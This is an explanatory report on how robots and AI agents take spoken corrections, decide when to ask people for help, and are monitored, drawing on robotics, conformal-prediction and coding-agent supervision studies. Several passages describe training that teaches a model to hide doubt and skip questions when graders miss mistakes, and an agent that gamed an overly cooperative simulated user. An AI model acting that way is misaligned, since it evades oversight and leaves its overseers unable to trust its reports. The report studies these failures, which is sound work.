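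Limits also need to reflect whether an instruction raises or lowers risk. A request to slow down or leave more space could reasonably come from anyone in the car, since a mistake usually delays the trip by only a few seconds. Permission to pass a stop sign, ignore an object or enter a closed road should require both an authorised speaker and some supporting evidence from the sensors. Requests to stop fall between the two because their risk depends on where the car stops, so Waymo's practice of letting the driving system choose the place seems right. A company could enforce all of these limits outside the driving model, in ordinary software that checks who is speaking and what kind of request it is before any words reach the model.

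## Tests of robots corrected in ordinary language

A robot arm at a table usually moves slowly enough for someone nearby to see a mistake coming and say what to do instead. In experiments published in 2024, short phrases such as "move to the left" considerably raised the success rates of real robots, and researchers then used the same phrases to retrain them. In other tests, instructions had little effect on what many robot models did, so speech can't correct robots that use those models, even if they perform their usual tasks well.

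### Where a correction enters

A robot's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many robots that accept spoken corrections have two policies. A high-level policy takes camera images and outputs a short command in words, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy takes that command and the latest images and moves the robot's arm. Because the command is in ordinary language, a person can replace it with one of their own.

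In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built such a system for a pair of robot arms with four cameras. The high-level policy issues a command every four seconds. If the arms are about to fail, a person says "stop" and then gives a correction, which goes directly to the low-level policy. The system stores the person's words with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke, to allow for reaction time. The researchers later retrain only the high-level policy on these records, so that it issues similar corrections itself.

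If *L* is the low-level policy, *h* the high-level policy's command and *u* the person's words, the rule is

action = L(images, u) if the person has intervened, and L(images, h) otherwise

This rule does not compare *u* with *h* or check whether *u* is sensible. A mistaken correction therefore goes straight to the arms, whereas Waymo's driving software may reject a remote assistant's advice.

In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) let people correct smaller movements. Their system uses one large model twice at each step. The model first produces a phrase such as "move arm forward" from the task and an image. It then produces the movement from the task, the image and the phrase. A person can read the phrase to see what the robot is about to do, and can type or speak a different one.

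The same phrase produces different movements in different tasks. "Move arm left" brings an oatmeal packet to a point just above a bowl in one task and fits a lid onto a jar in another. A fixed "left" button could not adapt the movement to the task. To get enough examples, software used the arm's recorded motion to label 100,000 demonstrations with more than 2,500 such phrases. Human labellers had often misjudged the direction because of the camera angle, and someone correcting a robot through a camera might make the same mistake.

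### What corrections achieved

Before these two systems, *Interactive Language* (2022) described a robot that arranged objects on a table into a shape while a person guided it by speech for five minutes. The robot could carry out 87,000 different short instructions. The person did the planning, and the robot needed a new instruction whenever it finished the last one, so the speech was closer to steering than to occasional correction. One person could still guide several robots at once.

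The 2024 systems can work without human help, so researchers could measure how much corrections improve their performance. Shi, Hu and colleagues tested three long tasks, with 20 trials for each result. They reported the improvements as ranges across the stages of each task, so the table below does the same.

| Task | Robot alone | With live corrections | Alone, after training on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
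| Pack three items into a small bag | 0% | 25–50% | 20–45% |
| Scoop three ingredients into a bag | 20% | 50–65% | 35–40% |
| Wipe sweets off a plate | 60% | 75–85% | 75–85% |
| RT-H's eight kitchen tasks, average | 40% | Close to 100% | 63% |

Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty. A robot that fails all 20 could still have a true success rate of about 15%. But performance on all three tasks improved at every stage, which would be unlikely by chance.

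Live corrections helped both systems, but the systems had different weaknesses. In bag packing, the robot still failed at least half the time with a person correcting it, because the low-level policy could not reliably carry out even good commands. Shi, Hu and colleagues conclude that further progress requires improving that policy. RT-H succeeded close to 100% of the time with a person's phrases, so it could already make the right movements and its main weakness was choosing them. Its tasks were also much shorter, which gave errors less time to accumulate.

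Training on corrections took little data. For bag packing, the stored corrections covered 2,028 short segments, compared with 41,517 in the original training data. RT-H needed 30 corrected episodes per task. After training on the corrections, the bag-packing robot began to issue commands such as "open the gripper wider" before trying again.

Belkhale and colleagues also compared correcting a robot in words with correcting it by remote control. They trained RT-2, an earlier model that has no intermediate phrases, on 30 episodes per task in which a person had corrected the arm by moving it remotely. Its average success rate fell from 25% to 13%. They suspect that there was too little data and that the person's movements differed too much from those the model had learned. The comparison used one round of training and two different starting models, so it doesn't establish that corrections in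 words generally improve a robot more than corrections by remote control.

Training on verbal corrections can also make a robot worse at a task. After such training, RT-H got worse at placing the oatmeal packet in the bowl. It usually grasped the packet but then kept choosing "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common among the corrections. The researchers could see the fault by reading the phrases RT-H chose, which is harder with a model that outputs only joint movements.

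### A robot reaches for the wrong cup

Suppose a white cup and a blue cup are on a table, and a robot reaches for the white one when its owner wants the blue one. If the robot can already pick up either cup, saying "the blue cup" may be enough to correct it. The low-level policy receives a new command and the arm changes direction.

The correction has to arrive in time. If the arm moves at 10 centimetres a second and the white cup is 30 centimetres away, the arm reaches it in three seconds. In that time, the owner takes a second to notice the mistake and another to speak, and the software takes a third to process the words. This delay does no harm if the cup is empty, but if it is full of coffee, the arm may have knocked it over. When Shi, Hu and colleagues had a robot pour nuts, they likewise found that the useful corrections came before it tipped the scoop.

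If the robot reaches for the white cup instead of the blue one every morning, the owner will want to correct it permanently. Retraining the high-level policy on the stored correction could do this. But in *Yell At Your Robot*, that policy receives only recent images and no description of the task, so it could learn to take the blue cup whenever both cups are in view, even when a guest has asked for the white one. RT-H's model receives the task in words, so it can in principle learn that the choice depends on the request.

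If the robot chooses the blue cup but its fingers slip off the glaze, a command can help only if the low-level policy has already learned another grip. If it hasn't, someone would have to record demonstrations of that grip, usually by moving the arm themselves, and retrain that policy.

Words are also a poor way to express small distances. "Left a little" could mean one centimetre or five, and the speaker's left may be the robot's right. If the gripper is 4 centimetres off and each correction halves the error, five corrections bring it within 2 millimetres, the clearance that one object in the bag-packing task required. At three seconds per correction, that takes 15 seconds, while a person moving the arm directly might need two seconds. Belkhale and colleagues report that corrections could be slower than remote control when the arm overshot its target. This was rare in familiar tasks, but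 they expect it to be more common in unfamiliar ones, where people would need to correct the robot most.

### Doing the task without the words

A robot can respond to "the blue cup" only if its actions depend on the words. Researchers often test robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time but, like some driving models, they may be recognising the scene and repeating the movements that went with it in training.

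*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the tasks in seven ways, including the camera's position, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera or the starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the wording reduced success much less, and further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely.

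A robot should treat "grab the mug" and "pick up the mug" alike, so the small effect of wording could mean that it understands both sentences, but it could also mean that it uses neither. Tests need to change the instruction in other ways to show which is true.

| Change to the instruction | Robot that uses the words | Robot that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Same request in other words | Does the same task | Does the same task |
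| No instruction | Stops or guesses | Does the same task |
| Different task in the same scene | Does the new task | Does the old task |

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which includes the kind of change in the last row, tested three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. All had scored above 90% on the standard tasks, but their success rates nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed slightly, even when the new task combined parts of tasks from the training data. The failures after objects moved show that the models had memorised where things were, in addition to ignoring words.

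Some models probably don't ignore instructions completely. According to *LangGap* (2026), rewording instructions in LIBERO-Plus lowered performance by 25.3%, whereas a model that ignored every word would have lost nothing.

*LangGap* also cites an audit of robot training data in which fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique, and presents this repetition as a reason models learn to ignore language. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the robot in *Yell At Your Robot* responded to spoken corrections even though its data was similarly repetitive. The bag-packing data had 1,054 distinct commands in 41,517 segments, or about 2.5%, and the figures for the other two tasks were between 1% and 2%. Spoken corrections still raised the robot's success rate by more than they could have if it had ignored them.

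The more important difference may be that its training data paired similar images with different commands. When the scoop was near the food, for example, both "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" were reasonable. A low-level policy can't predict the right movement from such an image alone, so it has to use the command. Training on several actions for each scene helped driving models in the same way.

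### Whether newer models use the words

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since 2025. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) quotes 83.9% for the VLANeXt model and 85.7% for π0.5. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) reports 85.5% for its own model. These scores are averages over all seven kinds of change, most of which don't involve language. A model that ignores the instruction does just as well when only the wording changes.

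π0.5 illustrates the difficulty. It is among the best models on LIBERO-Plus and also one of the three that nearly collapsed in *LIBERO-PRO*. The two results may come from differently trained versions, but they are compatible in any case, because a model can cope with new lighting and wording and still fail when someone asks for a different task. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes a model that did well on LIBERO-Plus after training only on the standard LIBERO data. That is good evidence that it tolerates changed surroundings, but weak evidence that it follows words, since the standard data is where other models learned to do without them.

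*ProGAL-VLA* deals with the problem more directly. Its software first matches the instruction to particular objects in the scene, and the policy that moves the arm receives this checked match instead of the raw sentence. In the paper's tests, this method had the highest success rate and the lowest score for "language ignorance", a measure of how little the instruction affects the robot's actions. The paper also tests instructions that are ambiguous about an object's attributes, much like the problem of the two cups. The method looks promising, but its developers ran the tests in simulation and gave the instruction at the start. A correction arrives when the arm is already moving towards the wrong object, and the images may then lead the policy to continue. The driving model SimLingo may have failed to change lanes for a similar reason.

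In a simple test, researchers could let a robot begin to reach for one of two cups, name the other at a random moment, and record how often and how quickly the arm changes course. In some trials they could name the cup the robot was already reaching for, to check that it doesn't switch whenever someone speaks.

Success rates can also miss behaviour that matters to a supervisor. *Is Success All You Need?* examines only successful attempts and tests whether a robot's movements deteriorate when conditions change. A robot that wanders before grasping the right cup counts as a success, but someone watching it would have trouble knowing when to step in.

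### General-purpose models in robots

In 2024, Shi, Hu and colleagues tried the general-purpose model GPT-4V as the high-level policy. Its commands included lowering a gripper already touching the table and releasing a sponge still mostly outside the bag. *Hi Robot* (2025) applied the two-level design to open-ended instructions. For a request such as "tidy up, but leave the glasses", the high-level model must generate the short commands itself.

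Google DeepMind now uses a similar division of work. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a model that reasons about a scene and organises a task, and stresses that robots must make decisions fast enough to keep up with the physical world. In November 2026 the company followed it with a new model for movement, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls its most capable vision-language-action model.

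The two kinds of model worked together in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). One tracked the workflow while the other moved a humanoid robot's arms and hands to pick metal brackets from bins and place them in the order the line needed. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. If there were 25, one failure would give 96%, and the true rate could be as low as about 80%. The trial is a real advance for a repetitive job, but it provides little evidence about correction because the robot had the same kind of task throughout.

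General-purpose language models can also control robots without a specialised model for movement. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task, could keep its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

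Progress has been fast on real robots too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and it was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks models that control robots, with general language models in the first two places, but robots are still slow and most real-world tasks remain unsolved.

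Nobody corrected the robot during the attempts that Artificial Analysis scored, so the results don't measure how well such models take advice. These models probably understand a far wider range of sentences than the 2024 robots did. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra chose the right object 90% of the time when it worked from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software, so it should rarely misunderstand a phrase like "the blue cup".

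Delay is a bigger obstacle. Toropov had to adjust for the model's slow responses, and *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, also lists the time between commands as a limitation. An arm that pauses while the model thinks gives a person more time to speak, but the correction may also take longer to have an effect. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for movement. In that setup, the fast controller could respond to "stop" at once while the language model interprets the rest of the sentence.

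A model that can interpret more sentences can also act on more harmful ones. Google DeepMind released a test with hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones, 凤凰网科技 reports. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The 99.5% score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms. The test also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as an owner saying "the other cup" without knowing that it contains bleach.

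### Remote control in the home

When a home robot lacks a skill, the company that sells it may have someone operate it remotely. 1X, a Californian company, sells a humanoid called NEO for about $20,000. DroneXL (2025) reported at NEO's launch that every task still needed a remote operator, who watched the inside of the home through the robot's cameras. That seems to conflict with 1X's own launch statements. Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit* quotes the company as saying that NEO folds laundry and tidies shelves after a simple verbal command. DroneXL's account is better evidence of what the robot could do then, because it was based on a journalist's hands-on test.

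1X's operators wear virtual-reality headsets and take control of NEO at times the owner has scheduled, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Notebookcheck describes the same arrangement for 2026, covering tasks that NEO cannot yet do alone, and expects people to keep doing some of the chores shown on 1X's website. None of these accounts gives the share of chores the operators do or how often they break something.

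The operator's role resembles remote driving, while a resident's spoken correction resembles remote assistance. An operator can make a robot load a dishwasher even if it has never learned how. The recorded movements can then train the robot's low-level policy, which the spoken corrections in *Yell At Your Robot* never changed. But the owner has to book the help in advance and let a stranger see into the home. Outside the booked session, only someone in the room can correct NEO if, for example, it reaches for the wrong cup.

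A resident also sees the table directly and knows which cup they want, so they are the best person to choose the object. An operator is more useful when the robot keeps dropping the cup. 1X could let its operators give verbal corrections too, and use full remote control only for movements the robot has not learned. Each operator could then probably help more robots, since saying a sentence takes less time than steering a robot through a whole chore. But the robot would have to follow spoken corrections reliably, and 1X has not published a test of that.

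## How a machine can decide when to ask

Spoken corrections work only while somebody is watching. An unwatched robot or vehicle has to decide for itself when to ask for help, and it may ask unnecessarily or fail to ask when it should. During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's vehicles asked people to confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicles could mostly manage alone. The vehicles that entered closed freeway lanes may not have asked anybody.

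### Comparing two costs

A machine should ask when acting alone would cost more, on average, than asking. Suppose its own choice is right with probability *p*, and a wrong action costs *H* more than a right one. Interrupting a person costs *c*, and waiting for the answer costs *w*. The answer is useless with probability *v*, in which case the machine falls back on its own choice. The answer is wrong with probability *e*, in which case the machine takes the wrong action. Asking is cheaper if

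(1 − p)H > c + w + [v(1 − p) + e]H

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) apply an equivalent rule to a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must work out why before it tries again. They measure penalties in retries. The penalty for a wrong repair is 10 retries higher than for the right one, the penalty for a question is 3, and waiting has no separate penalty. The person's answer is useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time.

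If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average loss is 6.0 from acting alone and 4.4 from asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the average loss is 2.0 from acting and 3.8 from asking, so it should act. The two are equal at about 59%. This break-even point rises to 82% if the question itself adds a loss of only 1, and if it adds 10 the robot should never ask. A larger loss from a wrong repair favors asking. If that loss were 100 instead of 10, even the robot that is right 80% of the time should ask, because the average loss would be 20 from acting and 11 from asking.

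The person's mistakes also limit when a robot should ask. Even if asking had no other drawbacks, such as delay, a robot that is right more than about 94% of the time would do better to act alone, because the person's wrong answers would add more errors than the right answers removed. This assumes the robot follows every definite answer, as the Waymo facing the school bus in Austin did.

Whether an agent should interrupt a person also depends on who else needs that person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. An agent can search old records for a missing detail, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the detail. A question that an agent could have settled by searching may delay one that only the person can answer, so an agent shouldn't decide whether to ask from its own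 uncertainty alone. The paper's method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules. The model assumes that the person is always right.

### Models that misjudge their own accuracy

The formula is easy to apply once *p* is known, but a model's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of *p*. Pathak and Krishna tested six small open vision-language models on the robot's failures. When the robot had dropped an object, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100. Another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause "cannot be determined".

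The models' requests for help didn't follow the costs either. Given the accuracy Pathak and Krishna measured for the two main models, the best policy was to always ask when a question cost less than about 5 and never ask when it cost more. Three of the six models asked every time at every cost from 1 to 10. Another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the cost was low. The study did not include larger models, which may do better.

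Asking still made the models more accurate. Without help, they did no better than a program that always guessed the most common cause, which would be right 40% of the time for dropped objects. When they asked, accuracy rose to between 70% and 81% in the four models with enough data. But those answers named the cause in the same words as the model's list of options. When the answer was an everyday remark such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model misread more of the answers and its accuracy fell from 79% to 54%.

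A robot's own sensors are sometimes a better source of information than a person. Simple software could identify the cause of an object's slip 99% of the time from the robot's force measurements, but only 55% of the time from camera images. Four of six models tested improved when they received the force data as ten lines of text. A robot should check such data before it asks a person for help.

### Conformal prediction

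A developer can check how a model's scores relate to correct answers in known cases, rather than relying on the model's stated confidence. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for making this check. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes up to four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each option.

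To set the threshold, the developers collect *N* calibration cases in which they know the right action. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the right action, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The developers sort the scores from smallest to largest and set the threshold *q* to the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where *ε* is the permitted error rate. With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest score.

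In a new case, the software keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.7, for example, the threshold is 0.3. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the software keeps both and the robot asks which to use. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, the software keeps only the plastic bowl and the robot uses it without asking. The robot also asks if the software keeps no actions.

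If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case the right action is kept. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A worse model usually keeps more actions, so the machine asks for help more often.

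For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration case by the step at which the model gave the right action its lowest probability, so that the permitted error rate applies to the whole task. They tested KnowNo on two real robots, one sorting toy food according to a person's tastes and the other handling objects in an office kitchen. "Simple Set" is a cruder method that adds actions in order of probability until the total passes a target. They adjusted it to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did in simulation.

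| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help on a smaller share of steps than Simple Set, by 14 percentage points in both tests, and succeeded about as often. It still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting tasks. When the researchers swapped its language model for the weaker GPT-3.5 and repeated the kitchen tasks without running the robot, the right-plan rate stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%.

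### What the guarantee covers

The 90% in the example is an average over new cases and over the possible sets of calibration cases. The true rate for a particular set of 99 typically differs from that average by about 3 percentage points, and it may be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold to be 99% sure of reaching their target with the cases they had.

The guarantee covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen, the robot met its target of 85% for choosing the right plan but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The method also assumes that the description of the scene is correct, so calibrating the language model cannot correct the error if the cameras miss the metal bowl.

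Ren and colleagues assume that people answer faithfully. If a robot asked for help in 67% of cases and people answered wrongly in 5% of those, its success rate could fall by about another 3 percentage points.

An average can also hide a complete failure in one kind of case. Suppose nine in ten calibration cases are routine and the rest are unusual. If the right action survives in every routine case but in no unusual one, coverage, the share of cases in which the right action survives, is the promised 90%. If unusual cases become three in ten after the robot goes into service, coverage falls to 70%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this problem of harder cases becoming more common after calibration.

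A situation that was absent from the calibration cases is a worse problem, because the guarantee fails when a person's help would be most useful. Suppose a vehicle's calibration cases all come from dry roads. It reaches a flooded one, and its model gives "continue" a probability of 0.95. Only that action remains, so the vehicle drives on without asking. The model might instead have spread its probability over several actions, which would have triggered a request, but the method doesn't ensure this because the new score no longer has an equal chance of taking each position.

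### Adjusting for unfamiliar situations

If developers know roughly how conditions have changed, they can correct for it. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. Software converts each question into numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier is trained on these numbers to tell calibration questions from new ones. A calibration question gets a high weight if the classifier rates it as likely to be new. On a large multiple-choice exam for language models, this method gave more reliable coverage than the standard one, especially when the calibration and new questions covered very different subjects.

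Reweighting needs some calibration cases that resemble the new ones. When there are none, the older weighted method that Lin and colleagues started from keeps every possible answer. They changed the formula to prevent this because a set containing every answer is no use to the user. But for a robot with a person on call, keeping every action would make it ask for help, which is probably the right response to a scene unlike any in its records.

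*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for adjusting to conditions that a vehicle can measure. In the paper's simulation, a vehicle shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and must leave room for errors in predicting their paths. It measures how fast the obstacles drift sideways, generates artificial calibration data to match, and adds a margin in case that data is wrong. Across ten changed environments, this kept coverage at the 90% target with almost no collisions. Safety violations were frequent when the vehicle used fixed calibration data and planned its path only once. The method suits changes that a vehicle can express as a number, such as heavier traffic, but it probably would not have warned a Waymo about a police traffic break.

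When something changes that nobody anticipated, a robot can at least detect that its situation is unfamiliar. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot model's internal features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a movement, with those from its training data. It measures the difference using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A feature that is 2 units from its average is unusual if it normally stays within half a unit, but ordinary if it often varies by 3. This detector needs no examples of failure, whereas *SAFE* (2025) learns from recordings of both successful and failed attempts. When *SAFE*'s failure score passes a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

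A situation can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. A kitchen with new wallpaper, for example, may be far from the training data, yet the wallpaper makes no difference to the task. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined business data from before and after the disruption of COVID-19. Two standard detectors flagged a change in every prediction task but couldn't distinguish the tasks where coverage collapsed from those where it held up. A robot that asked for help whenever such a detector fired would ask constantly. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) partly addresses this by separating strange images from ambiguous wording. Its robot reasons for longer when a situation is only partly unfamiliar and refuses to act only in more extreme cases.

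A monitor can also judge the machine's action. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model the early part of a driving clip, have it predict what the car should do, and compare the prediction with what the car did. On 235 artificial clips of odd scenes, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the whole clip at once. The monitor raised false alarms on 12% of the correct actions.

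The monitor was worst at catching the most dangerous errors. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. The median delay was 46.9 seconds, during which a vehicle at 65 mph travels almost 1.4 kilometres. False alarms would also be a burden on ordinary roads. If one clip in 1,000 showed a wrong action, there would be about 155 false alarms for every correct one. For now, this kind of monitor is better suited to choosing recordings for staff to review than to triggering help requests.

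### Learning from the answers

A robot can also use people's answers to become familiar with strange situations. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, a system that looks up similar demonstrations before each decision. A small added network estimates how far the robot's planned movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is too high, the robot asks for help. The researchers trained this network partly on misleading demonstrations so that it would learn when a demonstration misleads the robot.

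The researchers test each possible threshold by having the robot attempt a set of calibration tasks and counting its failures. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 20% and the robot fails 10 of 100 tasks at one threshold. If its true failure rate were 20%, it would fail 10 or fewer only about 0.6% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the threshold is safe. A correction makes the test stricter when they try many thresholds. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help.

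R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings. With one of the three robot models, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when the robot asked an expert for help at 49% of its decisions. Asking equally often but at random gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. The improvement is still small given that the robot handed over about half its decisions. The expert in these tests was another trained model, not a person.

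The robot stores each correction, and in later rounds it succeeded more often and asked for help less often. But each stored correction changes how the robot behaves, so the guarantee for the old threshold no longer holds. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrate with new cases after every update. A robotaxi company that changes its software every few weeks would need to do the same, with new cases that include any changes on the roads.

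### Asking too often and not asking

Companies have good reasons to train machines to ask less. If they penalise every question, however, they may teach the machine to hide its doubt. Suppose training subtracts *c* points for each question and *H* points for each mistake that the grader notices, and the grader notices a share *d* of them. If answers are always right, the machine scores best by asking only when

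(1 − p)dH > c

With *H* at 10 and *c* at 3, a machine whose mistakes are all noticed should ask whenever it is less than 70% likely to be right. If the grader sees every question but notices only a quarter of the mistakes, the expected penalty for acting without asking is at most 2.5, which is less than *c*, so the best policy is never to ask.

Tests can encourage the same habit. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that a test that scores only the final result gives a lucky guess the same credit as a checked answer. They removed essential details from 300 programming and database tasks and measured precision, the share of an agent's questions that were relevant, and recall, the share of gaps that it asked about. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to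 fill four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, with 54% precision; newer models have since replaced both. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks.

Other training runs have produced models that ask too little or too much. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports one in which a model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three. Other runs with the same method didn't have this problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent learned to ask whether there was anything else it should know,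 because the overly cooperative simulated user would then reveal the next part of the task. The researchers had to make the simulated user stricter during training.

A more careful penalty can reduce questions safely, at least in simple settings. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to guide a robot in a grid world with six possible actions. Their training penalises the model for keeping several candidate actions only if the right one is among them. If the right action is missing, the model is trained only to raise that action's probability. They then calibrated the model as in KnowNo. The share of steps with a help request fell from 12.7% to 9.7%, and the share of correct plans stayed at 98.7%. In 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, the trained model asked for help in 6% of steps, and 98.1% of its plans were correct. These missions were of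 the same four types as before, so this was a mild test of novelty.

A falling help rate looks the same whether a machine has become more capable or has merely stopped asking. A company could find out which by having people review a random sample of cases where the machine acted alone. Sampling more heavily from scenes that a detector marks as unfamiliar would probably find more mistakes for the same effort, but reviewers would still need some ordinary-looking scenes because the detector can miss unfamiliar ones.

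## What the pattern implies for overseeing general agents

A general agent is an AI system that carries out varied tasks with many steps, usually on a computer and with little supervision. Coding agents, which write and run software, are the most common kind so far. Like a robotaxi, a coding agent can stop and ask a person for input, either through a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action such as running a command, or by asking what the user meant. No robotaxi company publishes how often its vehicles ask for help, but there are several public counts of how often coding agents ask.

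### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026, including a sample of 500,000 sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds figures on permission prompts from summer 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the table, a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

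| Behaviour | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User lets every action run without approval | About 20% of newer users' sessions, over 40% by a user's 750th session | Anthropic, February |
| User interrupts the agent | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic, February |
| User interrupts the agent | 3.5–5.2% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Agent stops to ask for clarification | 3.0–3.2% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
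| User corrects or rejects finished work | About 46% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| User rejects a permission prompt | 3% of prompts | Anthropic, August |
| User rejects a proposed plan | 39% of plans | Anthropic, August |

Experienced users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more. Anthropic sees this as a shift from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The pattern may also arise because people who stay for 750 sessions trusted the agent more from the start, and they may give it harder tasks that need more correction.

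Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found more interruptions than questions. The two studies may have counted different things. The reasons Anthropic lists for Claude Code stopping include gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), as well as offering a choice of approaches (35%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and seeking approval before an action (11%).

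In the independent data, users corrected the agent about 15 times as often as it asked them a question. An agent couldn't have foreseen all of those corrections, since people change their minds and realize what they want only when they see a draft. But the difference is large enough to suggest that agents often keep working when a question would have saved work.

Anthropic's figures cover only one company's models, and Claude itself classified the sessions because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them. Baumann and colleagues also used language models to label the corrections, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical. Almost all of this evidence concerns programming, where a user can often run the code to see whether it works.

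### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many harmless ones. The 3% rejection rate is weak evidence of it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would reject only 0.1% of commands. People may also reject plans more often simply because they prefer another approach. Researchers can measure attention only if they know which requests are dangerous.

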